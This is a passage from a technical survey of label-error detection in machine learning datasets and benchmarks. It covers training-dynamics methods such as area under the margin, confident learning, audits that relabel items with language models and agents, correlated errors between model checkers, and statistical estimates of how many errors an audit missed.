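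The margin should therefore work better when annotators confuse specific pairs of classes. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) tested this on CIFAR-100 by changing 20% of the labels and letting each method flag 20% of the items. When each class could be mistaken for only one other class, ranking by the final loss missed 49% of the errors and ranking by the final margin missed 30%. When the wrong labels were random, loss did slightly better, missing 13% while the margin missed 16%.

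Both scores can also come from the training process instead of the finished model. The best-known method of this kind is the area under the margin, or AUM, from Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*. It averages an item's margin over the T passes that training makes through the data:

AUM = (1/T) × Σ (score of the given label − highest score of any other label)

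The scores are the network's raw outputs, before it converts them into probabilities.

Suppose a photograph of a bird has the label "dog". Each time the network trains on that photograph, it becomes more likely to answer "dog". But it also trains on thousands of correctly labelled birds, which teach it to answer "bird" for similar photographs. For most of training it therefore scores "bird" above "dog", and the margin is negative. The network may eventually memorise the wrong label, but the average still includes the earlier passes, so AUM can do without cross-validation.

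AUM ranks items but doesn't provide a cut-off for flagging them. To find one, Pleiss and colleagues move a random subset of items into a made-up extra class before training. No item belongs in that class, so the moved items' AUM values indicate what to expect from mislabeled items. The method flags any remaining item whose AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile of the moved items' values. It then repeats the process with a different subset to check the items moved the first time. Both runs stop about halfway through normal training, before the network has memorized much.

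The method's precision and recall were both at least 90% on datasets with many artificially added random errors. On CIFAR-100 as published, it flagged 13% of the training labels, and removing those items lowered the test error from 33.0% to 31.8%. On ImageNet it flagged under 3%, and removing them made no clear difference.

A lower test error doesn't prove that the flagged labels were wrong. The later benchmark study by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller confirmed errors in about 6% of CIFAR-100's test labels. That figure is a minimum, but if the training labels are about as accurate, many of the 13% may have been correct labels on confusing pictures.

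Systematic errors are much harder for AUM to detect. If 40% of birds have the label "dog", the network learns to give every bird roughly a 60% chance of being a bird and 40% of being a dog. The margins of the mislabeled birds are only slightly negative, well above those of the fake class, so the method misses them. With 40% random errors in CIFAR-10, cleaning with AUM reduced the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%. With 40% systematic errors, cleaning only reduced it from 43.7% to 41.3%.

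### Correct labels that look wrong

Suppose photograph 10 is correctly labeled as a donkey, but the donkey has long shaggy hair and no other animal in the dataset looks like it. The model gets it wrong because cross-validation holds out the only example of such a donkey from its training data.

The same thing can happen to a whole subgroup. For example, a model might assign a 90% probability of "healthy wrist" to an x-ray of a hairline crack that is correctly labelled "fracture". The x-ray's loss is then 2.3 and its margin is −0.80, the same as for photograph 6. If photograph 6 is a mislabelled donkey, neither number separates that error from the correctly labelled crack. The crack's AUM will probably be negative too, because the many x-rays of healthy wrists push the network towards "no fracture" for similar images, just as the correctly labelled birds did.

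Pleiss and colleagues argue that AUM is less prone to this confusion than loss. Their example of a correctly labelled item that is hard to learn is an uncommon breed of dog. In their plots for CIFAR-10, the dogs that were hard to learn still had positive margins on average. This makes sense if an unusual dog still looks more like other dogs than like anything else. But a hairline crack may well look more like a healthy wrist than like a complete break, in which case the argument doesn't apply. Even in their own data, when they corrupted 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels, up to 40% of the correctly labelled pictures had a negative AUM.

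The mistake matters most if a team deletes flagged items without reviewing them. In the earlier example of 1,000 correctly labelled fractures, the model missed 27 of 900 ordinary breaks and 40 of 100 hairline cracks. Flagging every disagreement would produce 67 false alarms and find no real errors. Deleting those items would remove 3% of the ordinary breaks and 40% of the hairline cracks. Deleting them from training data would probably make the next model even worse at detecting hairline cracks, while deleting them from test data would raise the current model's score on fractures to 100%.

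Small classes have a similar problem, but it is easier to fix. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that models are often under-confident about small classes, so detectors wrongly flag many of their items. It found that calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right, prevented these false alarms. Confident learning's class thresholds serve much the same purpose. But a hidden subgroup has no threshold of its own, so hairline cracks are judged by the threshold for "fracture", which mostly reflects the model's confidence on ordinary breaks.

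Examples that confuse a model may be clear to a person. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the label errors confident learning proposed in CIFAR-10 did not match well with human judgements of the same pictures. This is a good reason to have people review the flagged items and to let them mark an item as "correct but unusual". If many of the items they mark this way show hairline cracks, they have found a hidden subgroup.

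### Ten well-known test sets

The largest early test of confident learning on real errors was a 2021 study of ten widely used benchmark datasets. Northcutt and colleagues searched the test sets of seven, and all the data in the three that had no separate test set.

Five crowdworkers checked each item. They could choose the given label, the label the model predicted, both or neither, and saw clear examples of the two classes for comparison. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five chose the given label.

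| Dataset | Contents | Flagged items checked | Errors confirmed | Share confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | tiny photographs | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | tiny photographs | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs of objects | 2,360 | 458 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
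| QuickDraw | sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news | online discussion posts | 93 | 82 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

The workers checked every flagged item in all but two datasets. They checked random samples in QuickDraw, where the program flagged about 6.8 million items, and in Amazon Reviews, where it flagged about 533,000. On average across datasets, they confirmed 51% of the flags they checked, and the error rate was 3.3%. The true rate is higher because this figure counts only errors that the program flagged. Experts later found many more among ImageNet photographs it had not flagged.

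The share of flags confirmed as label errors varied widely, from 15 of 100 on MNIST to 82 of 93 on 20news and 275 of 307 on AudioSet. One likely reason is that some datasets contain fewer errors. When almost every label is right, as in MNIST, even a good model's mistakes can outnumber the wrong labels. But error rates can't fully explain the variation, because 20news has a fairly low estimated error rate and one of the highest shares of confirmed flags.

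Many of the false alarms were correct labels on unusual pictures. One photograph showed only a small part of an old sewing machine. Another, labelled as an aeroplane, was taken from the cockpit and showed the runway ahead and only part of the plane's nose. Others showed a badly drawn "5" and a drinking straw used as a pole in a miniature village.

Some of the confirmed errors are also doubtful. An item counts as an error even if two workers chose the given label, two chose the model's label and one chose "neither". No answer had a majority for 598 of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet and 552 of the 725 in IMDB. Such items are better described as ambiguous, so the 51% is somewhat too high if a label error requires agreement.

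The crowdworkers seem to have been reliable enough. Experts reviewed a subset of the flagged ImageNet photographs, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' 5 seconds. The experts judged 41.4% of the labels to be wrong, and the workers 42.2%. They differed more on the correct label, with experts more often choosing "neither". The workers saw only two candidate labels and may not have known that a better one existed.

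Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of models, so Northcutt and colleagues calculated how common such errors would have to be before a different model came out ahead. They removed correctly labelled photographs at random, which raised the share of corrected ones in the test set. ResNet-50 beat the smaller ResNet-18 at the original share of 2.9%, but ResNet-18 overtook it at about 9%. This result is fairly convincing because the choice of photographs should, if anything, have helped ResNet-50, whose predictions supplied the suggested labels.

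They report a similar change on CIFAR-10, where a small network overtook a larger one after the share rose by about 5 percentage points. But that result is based on only 18 corrected photographs.

### Eighteen methods on nine text datasets

Klie and colleagues compared 18 methods on nine English datasets. Some of the datasets have one label for each sentence or review, and others have labels for individual words or names. In three of the nine, the researchers changed 5% of the labels at random. In a fourth, words on which two annotators disagreed counted as errors. The other five contained real mistakes that people had corrected.

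For methods that give a yes-or-no verdict, they measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The simplest method, flagging every item where a cross-validated model disagreed with the label, did best overall. Its average F1 score was 0.49, compared with 0.39 for confident learning. Both averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to low scores. A vote among several different models scored 0.45. Among methods that rank items, ranking by loss did about as well as more complicated alternatives.

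Scores differed more between datasets than between the best methods. Simple disagreement scored 0.81 on a set of travel enquiries with random errors, but 0.32 on CoNLL-2003, a collection of news articles in which annotators labelled names as people, places, organisations or other things. Confident learning scored 0.80 on one dataset with random errors, the highest of the yes-or-no methods, but 0.24 on CoNLL-2003. Random errors were not always easy to find. On a set of film reviews that contained them, no yes-or-no method scored above 0.35.

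CoNLL-2003 was difficult largely because its annotators had been inconsistent. For example, they labelled "Japan" as a place when it meant the national football team, but labelled the football club Fiorentina as an organisation. A model trained on many teams labelled as places learns to predict that label, so its predictions give little reason to suspect another such case. Of the 293 corrections in this dataset, 165 were each found by fewer than four of the 16 applicable methods, and about three quarters of those 165 were inconsistencies.

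Two methods that count how often the same word gets different labels found 63% of the inconsistencies of medium difficulty, compared with 13% for confident learning. But they found only 29% of the plain mistakes that at least half of the 16 methods caught, while confident learning found 66%. Running both kinds of method is therefore probably worthwhile when the same words recur often.

The scores also depend on how people found the reference errors. The IMDb corrections came from the 2021 benchmark study, so they include only errors that confident learning had already flagged. A different method that found a new error would have scored lower for it.

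### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons use newer networks and more datasets with real errors, and they mostly favour averages taken over training. Pickler and colleagues tested about two dozen combinations of scores and averaging methods in 17 settings. Each method could flag as many items as there were wrong labels. The table gives the share of wrong labels that each one missed in four settings with real errors:

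| Method | CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | Clothing photographs, 38% wrong | Food photographs, 19% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the end of training | 34% | 16% | 32% | 44% |
| Area under the margin | 24% | 13% | 29% | 38% |
| Margin of averaged probabilities | 23% | 13% | 28% | 35% |
| Confident learning, choosing by class | 37% | 17% | 38% | 45% |

The third method averages the model's probabilities over all passes through the data and then takes the margin. It was the best or close to the best in nearly every setting, and Pickler and colleagues recommend it as the default. The averaged margin still missed fewer errors than confident learning when each version of confident learning chose how many items to flag and the averaged margin flagged the same number. Having to flag a fixed number of items therefore does not fully explain confident learning's lower results.

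Confident learning can still be useful because a real audit team, unlike the experimenters, doesn't know how many labels are wrong. Confident learning estimates that number, which the averaged margin cannot do on its own. A team could use confident learning to decide how many items to review and the averaged margin to choose them, though with a poor estimate, reviewers would still check too many items or too few.

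Cross-validation may also be unnecessary. In the benchmark, the area under the margin usually worked better with predictions from an ordinary training run than with cross-validated ones. Pickler and colleagues suggest that each cross-validation model is weaker because it trains on less data, and that probabilities from different models may not be comparable. This result is compatible with the large losses in the text study, where a finished model predicted the labels it had memorised. Stopping early or averaging over training avoids much of that problem.

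Sometimes a team has only the finished model and its training data. Li and colleagues developed a method for this case that computes how the network would have to change to fit each label better. If a photograph labelled "dog" shows a cat, the pattern of changes differs from that of a typical dog photograph. The method relabels the photograph as the closest other class and flags it if the new pattern fits that class better. On the networks that had memorised almost all their wrong labels, it found between 31% and 72% of the errors, and at least 94% of its flags were right. Confident learning was about as good at ranking the labels, but flagged them less precisely and took about 100 times as much computation.

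*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares embeddings instead of predictions. It treats each class as a cloud of points and flags an item that fits another class's cloud better than that of its labeled class. On several medical image datasets, the method found many more errors than established methods without lowering precision. A rare subgroup that lies far from the rest of its class could cause false alarms.

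None of these methods works well when most of the labels in a class are wrong. One class in the clothing photographs had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most of the methods Pickler and colleagues tested did no better than chance on it. Object detection is also difficult, because a program has to detect missing boxes. Penquitt and colleagues found that every method they tried struggled with real errors in street and everyday scenes, although earlier studies had reported good results on artificial errors.

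## Checking labels with language models and agents

Confident learning and similar methods can miss systematic errors because they usually train a model on the labels they are checking. A language model can instead judge items from written instructions, without training on the dataset's labels, so it may catch these errors, although it makes systematic errors of its own.

### Relabelling with several models and prompts

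Suppose each item pairs a source text with a claim, and the label records whether the claim is consistent with the text. Auditors write several prompts that ask in different words whether the claim is consistent, to be answered with 1 for "consistent" or 0 for "inconsistent". They send every prompt to several models and record the probability each model gives each answer. If a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, auditors can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

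A program then averages the probabilities. With two models and two prompts, the four probabilities of "consistent" might give

(0.99 + 0.97 + 0.98 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.96

If the existing label is "inconsistent", the models' average prediction contradicts it with 96% confidence. The auditors choose a threshold, such as 95%, and send items above it to human reviewers. If the last probability were 0.40, the average would fall to 0.835, which still contradicts the label but is too low to send the item to review. Averaging makes the result depend less on the wording of one prompt or the quirks of one model.

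### Experts, crowd workers and models on four datasets

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tested this procedure on four English datasets about factual consistency. They took 160 random items from each and relabelled them with GPT-4 and PaLM 2, using four prompts per model. Two experts then judged the items on which the models' average disagreed with the original label. The last column divides the errors the experts found by the number of disagreements:

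| Dataset | Text to judge | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Share of disagreements confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | dialogue responses | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | factual claims | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

In one BEGIN item, the source text called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The response was "She is the nominee in 2016", and the original label was "inconsistent". The models gave "consistent" a probability of 98%, and the experts agreed. In a PAWS item labelled "consistent", the paraphrase changed a man's twin, Charles, into his "twin father", and the models gave the label a probability of 4%.

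The models were wrong in more than half of all the cases where they disagreed with a dataset's label. When they disagreed with more than 95% confidence, over two thirds of the labels were errors.

The experts, two of the paper's authors, worked separately and without seeing the original label or the models' answer. They agreed on 76% of the items at first and on 93% after discussing their differences. Most changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one expert had noticed a contradiction that the other had missed. A single expert would have judged these items much less reliably.

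The experts did not review items on which the models agreed with the original label. The study counted all those labels as correct, so it could not detect errors that the models repeated. In MNBM, 97 of the 160 items went unreviewed for this reason. If five of those labels were wrong, the dataset's error rate would be 20% instead of 16.9%, and the models would have missed five of 32 errors. The error rates of 6% to 21% are therefore minimums for these samples, and the models' recall is unknown.

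The same rule affects the comparison with crowd workers. Nahum and colleagues had three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, label each of 400 items. Pairs of workers agreed 60.5% of the time, barely more than chance would produce. Their Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.07. GPT-4's kappa across its four prompts was 0.71, but this is more like asking one annotator the same question four times. A fairer comparison is the agreement between four different models, which was 0.52.

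The models also matched the corrected labels much better than the crowd workers did. Part of this advantage came from the scoring rule, which would have marked a worker down for spotting an error that the models shared. But the workers did little better than chance against the original labels too, so the rule probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Trained annotators might have done much better. These workers had minimal qualifications, and the researchers rejected 49% of their submissions for reasons such as meaningless or copied explanations.

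Crowd labeling and GPT-4 differ most clearly in cost. The 1,200 accepted crowd labels cost $572 including two small pilots, or about 48 cents each. Running one GPT-4 prompt over all 640 items cost about $4.50, or 0.7 cents per label, and took eight minutes.

Correcting the test labels changed the ranking of nine models. GPT-4 rose from third to first, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the original labels, fell from second to eighth, probably because it had learned some of the annotators' mistakes. But GPT-4 had also helped choose which labels the experts reconsidered, and every correction moved the label towards GPT-4 and PaLM 2's joint answer. Some other models, including Llama 3, improved by similar amounts, so bias towards those two models can't fully explain the gains.

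Nahum and colleagues also tried cleaning training data without human review. Where the models' confident predictions differed from the label, changing the label or removing the item improved a small model by up to 4%. Changing the label worked better than removing the item when confidence was high. Changing randomly chosen labels did not help.

When errors are very common, flagging likely errors for review saves less human work. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examined two datasets that translate English sentences into formal logic. About 42% of the items had annotation errors, and correcting them raised language models' accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points. The paper also describes how to use language models to direct reviewers to the items most likely to be wrong. Even a perfect detector would flag about 117 of the 275 items checked in FOLIO.

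### When the label is a set of tests

In many newer benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, the label is a set of tests or a grading program. Errors in these labels often come from a mismatch between two parts of the task, so a reviewer who checks each part separately can easily miss them.

BenchGuard, a tool from Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, looks for such mismatches. It puts the instruction, the reference solution, the grading program and a description of the computing environment into one prompt. A language model then checks whether:

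- the reference solution does what the instruction asks
- the grading program measures the same thing
- the instruction contains all the necessary information
- the task can run in its environment

Finally, the model merges duplicate findings, counting two reported problems as one if a single repair would fix both. Each finding must cite the relevant file and lines so that a person can check it.

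Tu and colleagues tried BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts helped review. It found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. One task's instructions specified the file "ecg_1000hz.csv", but the reference solution read "bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv". Another task asked for molecules in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the grading program looked for drug names. Researchers cannot use these 12 defects to measure BenchGuard's recall, because the audit discovered them.

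The test on BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, was more independent. Experts had already re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 separate issues. The table gives the number of issues that each model identified exactly, without running any code:

| Model | Issues found, of 24 | Findings to review | Cost for 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 114 | $0.53 |
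| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 43 | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 66 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 58 | $3.64 |
| Any of the five | 20 | 383 | $14.38 |

Together, the five models found 20 issues, seven more than the best one alone. Requiring at least three models to find an issue would have reduced the total to 11. For this kind of audit, collecting every model's findings therefore seems better than taking a majority vote, if someone has time to read them. The total of 20 depends somewhat on how strictly findings are matched to issues. The researchers used Gemini 3.0 Flash for the matching and confirmed its exact matches by hand, but using two other models would have given totals of 19 and 17.

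Of the 383 findings, only 111 at least partly matched the experts' revisions. Another 24 pointed to strong contradictions, but many were duplicates, and they involved only five tasks. The rest included complaints about scoring without evidence of harm, objections to defensible scientific choices, and requests for information the task already supplied. Even so, a person needed less than an hour to sort through them.

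In one of those five tasks, the reference solution dropped two samples, KL3 and WL3, which the instruction never mentioned. All five models noticed this, but the expert reviewers had not recorded it. Tu and colleagues suggest that the program's author knew why the samples had to be dropped, so didn't think to mention it. In another task, the experts recognised that the phrase "frequency ratio" was ambiguous, but none of the models did.

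### What agents add

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to open files and run commands, so it can test for a suspected error instead of only reading the task. To check whether a hidden test requires a particular function name, it can write a correct solution with a different name and see whether the solution fails. It can also study earlier attempts and look more closely at any line of a test where several sensible solutions failed.

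Simply rerunning a benchmark's reference solutions can reveal tasks that have broken since their release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that models carry out by typing commands. They repaired 28 tasks, 12 of which depended on something that had since changed, such as a software package or a web page. Cheaper models often disagreed about which tasks had this fault, but rerunning the reference solutions exposed it because they no longer passed.

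The agents flagged 20 of the 28 repaired tasks and 15 that were not repaired, for a recall of 71% and a precision of 57%. These figures measure agreement with the repaired benchmark. The agents helped decide which tasks to repair, so their recall might be lower on an independent list of faults.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest audit of this kind, described in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Their agents examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of them. For each task, the agent had to imagine giving only the instructions to five competent developers. The task had a fault if the tests would reject most of their solutions. The average cost was about $0.60 per task in the six benchmarks where the team measured it.

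People checked 56 of the major faults that the agents had found without seeing any attempts at the tasks, and fully confirmed 73%. They confirmed 92% in a separate check of 25 major faults from SWE-bench Verified, where the agents had also seen attempts and test results. The samples came from different benchmarks, so the extra information may not explain all of the difference.

Without seeing attempts at the problems, the agents found major faults in 21 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems and minor ones in 36. OpenAI's engineers had found about 82 flawed problems in the 138 they rechecked. Even if all 57 flags were correct, the agents must have missed at least 25 problems that the engineers considered flawed. Some of that difference may come from how serious a fault had to be for each group to count it.

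### SWE-Bench Pro: agents and engineers on the same tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported the most direct comparison between agents and human reviewers. It covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best models' scores on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

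An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. These then went through two reviews:

| | Agents with a researcher | Human engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Who examined each task | several independent agent runs | five experienced software engineers |
| What they worked from | the full code, the tests and earlier attempts, with the ability to run code | the task description, tests and reference solution, then the automated analysis |
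| Final decision | one researcher, using the agents' summaries | the engineers, with further review of disagreements |
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |

Of the 286 tasks that both reviews covered, one review judged 200 to be broken and the other 249, so they must have agreed on at least 163. The fault categories chosen by the engineers and the agents overlapped in 74% of cases. The agents evidently could find many of the same faults as the engineers' review, which was much more labour-intensive and needed at least 1,430 individual human judgements.

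The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one of the faulty tasks, which came from the OpenLibrary project. The instructions asked for one space, but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

The engineers and agents differed most on tests that checked too little of the requested work, which let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). A likely reason is that overly strict tests produce failed attempts that an agent can investigate, while weak tests produce passes that look like successes. To find a weak test, a reviewer has to list every requirement of the task and notice which ones the test leaves out.

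It is unclear which review was more accurate. The agents may have missed some broken tasks, and the engineers may have been too strict. An instruction that looks incomplete can become clear when read with the surrounding code, which the agents could explore. The comparison also did not fully separate human from automated review, because a researcher made the final decision in the agents' review and the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own opinion.

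Neither the agents nor the engineers examined the 445 tasks that the initial filter did not flag, so neither review shows what the filter missed. If one in ten of those tasks were broken, the engineers' total would rise by about 44 tasks, from 34% to 40% of the benchmark. Weak tests could be especially common among the missed tasks if the filter, like the agents, tended to miss faults that let models pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

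Buchanan and colleagues did check unflagged tasks in a smaller audit, in which their agents and human reviewers examined the same 34 tasks, chosen at random from an early version of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 other benchmarks. The agents flagged 14 tasks, 12 of which were defective. The agents missed several other defects, including a wrong reference answer, a question with two plausible answers and a grading program that could give different results each time it ran. Catching these may require subject knowledge or repeated runs, as well as careful reading of the code.

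### When the checker makes the same mistakes

If a benchmark's reference answer is wrong and most language models would give the same wrong answer, a model checking the benchmark does not flag the question, so nobody reviews it. The models being tested are then marked correct for giving that answer. If the reference answer is right but most models would give the same wrong answer, the checker flags the question, and a hurried reviewer may replace the right answer with the wrong one.

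Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. The overlap was greater between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models in which, on some benchmarks, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match only a third of the time.

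Better models may not solve this problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. A better checker should make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be the same as the tested model's.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation:

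n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

At the same average correlation, even a very large number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones, because the formula approaches 1/0.21, or about 4.8, as judges are added. Raising the confidence threshold may not help either, because in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge.

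Shared mistakes matter less when a person can check the evidence directly. If an agent reports that a test requires a function name missing from the instructions, a reviewer can open both files and confirm it. The reviewer can also execute the reference solution to see whether it still runs. Judgements about medicine or the meaning of a sentence are harder to verify, so a reviewer is more likely to accept the model's reasoning.

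This kind of evidence can correct false alarms but doesn't help find errors the models never report. Using models from several developers should catch some of these errors, as it did for BenchGuard. To find errors that all the models share, people need to review some of the items where the models agree with the existing labels. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and identify the mistakes they share.

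## Measuring how many label errors an audit missed

Suppose a program flags 500 of the 10,000 items in a dataset, and reviewers confirm that 255 of the flagged labels are wrong. Precision is 51%, the same as the average Northcutt and colleagues found across ten datasets. The team can correct those 255 labels, but it doesn't know what share of all the errors they are, because the reviewers didn't check the other 9,500 items. Recall could be anywhere from under 3% (255/9,755), if all the unchecked labels are wrong, to 100%, if they are all right.

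Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Their proof covers any program that selects items for people to review, such as a search for documents relevant to a lawsuit. If people judge only the selected items, no method can guarantee a useful limit on how many relevant items the program missed.

### Sampling the unflagged items

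The remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged items too. Suppose reviewers check 500 of the 9,500 and find 10 errors, a rate of 2%. Then:

missed errors ≈ 0.02 × 9,500 = 190

recall ≈ 255 / (255 + 190) = 57%

Only 2% of the unflagged items are mislabeled, but there are so many unflagged items that they contain over 40% of the errors.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only ten errors. The Wilson interval for 10 errors in 500 items is about 1.1% to 3.6%, or 104 to 346 missed errors. Recall is therefore plausibly between 42% (255/601) and 71% (255/359).

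A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the program missed none. With n items and no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 500 items that is 0.6%, or up to 57 missed errors in this dataset. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, checked 40 tasks in which the auditors had found no inconsistency. The check found no errors, but by this formula up to 7% of such tasks could still have one.

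If the team wants a guarantee, choosing the sample more cleverly can save only a limited amount of work. To rule out 95 or more missed errors among the 9,500 items, reviewers need to check about 295 random items and find no errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that even a method that picks each item based on earlier results needs at least about 90 reviews on average to be 95% reliable.

The guarantee also requires the team to settle on the flagging program before looking at the sample. If the team uses the ten missed errors to improve the program, it needs a fresh sample to measure the new recall.

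When a sample contains few errors, reviewers' false alarms can distort this estimate. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of correct labels, they will report about 15 errors instead of 10, and estimated recall falls to 47%. A second reviewer should check those 15 items.

### Dividing the review budget

Reviewing flagged items is the quicker way to find errors. In the example, reviewers find one error for every two flagged items they check, compared with one for every 50 unflagged items. But if the only goal is to estimate recall, most of the reviews should go to the unflagged items. For a fixed total, the estimate is most precise when the number of reviews in each group is roughly proportional to

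√((1 − p) / p)

where p is the group's error rate. This gives 0.98 for the flagged items (p = 0.51) and 7 for the unflagged ones (p = 0.02), so about 12% of the reviews should go to flagged items. The table compares this split with some alternatives:

| Flagged items reviewed | Unflagged items reviewed | Errors found | Plausible range for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 255 | 3% to 100% |
| 500 | 500 | about 265 | 42% to 71% |
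| 120 | 880 | about 79 | 45% to 69% |
| 500 | 2,000 | about 295 | 50% to 65% |

With 1,000 reviews, the best split for measurement narrows the range by only five percentage points and finds 186 fewer errors. A team that wants to correct its data should usually review all the flagged items and spend the rest of its budget on a random sample of the others. The 120/880 split makes more sense for comparing error-finding programs, or when the program has flagged far more items than the team can review. The team won't know the error rates in advance, but it can estimate them roughly from a pilot of about 100 items from each group.

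If reviewers check only some of the flagged items, the error rates among flagged and unflagged items are both uncertain. To guarantee a minimum recall, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari combine a low estimate of the errors among flagged items with a high estimate of those among unflagged items. The team can split the permitted 5% risk of being wrong unevenly, for example 1% for the flagged sample and 4% for the unflagged one, which usually contributes more of the uncertainty. The team has to choose the split before seeing the results.

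Reviewers can also sample some groups more heavily, such as items that the program almost flagged, as long as they then weight the results by each group's share of the dataset. The CyberGym auditors rechecked 90 of 1,400 tasks, taking extra tasks from categories where they had reported an inconsistency. They found two wrong verdicts, both in a category of 149 tasks from which they had sampled 25. The raw error rate is 2/90, or 2.2%, but the weighted rate is (149/1,400) × (2/25), or 0.85%. Across all 1,400 tasks, the weighted rate gives an estimate of about 12 wrong verdicts, compared with about 31 from the raw rate.

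Even a good estimate of overall recall doesn't show which errors the program missed. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model marked job postings as remote with about 95% precision, checked against the text. Removing the wrongly marked postings hardly changed the estimated link between remote work and pay. The paper argues that the important questions are how many remote jobs the model missed in each group of postings, and which ones. A label audit can also compare the errors it missed with those it caught, but ten missed errors are too few to estimate recall for each class.

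### Relabelling pedestrians

Re-annotation is a more thorough check because people label everything again and compare the result with the old labels. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025) did this for pedestrians in KITTI, a collection of street photographs used in self-driving research. Annotators drew a box around every person they could find. Eleven people then judged whether each box contained a real human, and eleven judged what the person was doing. If they disagreed, more people answered.

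This revealed between 206 and 862 missing or badly placed boxes in 1,497 images that originally had 896 pedestrian boxes. The higher count includes tiny or unclear figures and people in areas the original annotators had deliberately skipped.

The researchers then tested several methods of finding these errors automatically. Each starts with an object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects, and looks for places where its boxes differ from the labels. The labels contained 330 errors involving pedestrians who were clear and at least 25 pixels tall. One detector's boxes covered 186 of these errors and another's covered 260, so reviewers who checked every box would have missed 44% or 21% of them. When smaller and less certain pedestrians were included, the methods missed up to 66% of the errors.

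The object detectors were the main limit, because a method cannot flag an unlabelled pedestrian where the detector draws no box. The methods still saved time. Most could find 150 to 200 errors with no more human effort than the least laborious way of labelling the images from scratch.

### Relabelling four collections

In their 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues extended this work to seven kinds of object in KITTI and to three other collections: Cityscapes, which also shows street scenes, and COCO and Pascal VOC, which show everyday scenes. They paid for 5,000 hours of annotation, which followed four steps:

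1. Three annotators in turn marked every object of a given class with a point, adding any that the previous ones had missed.
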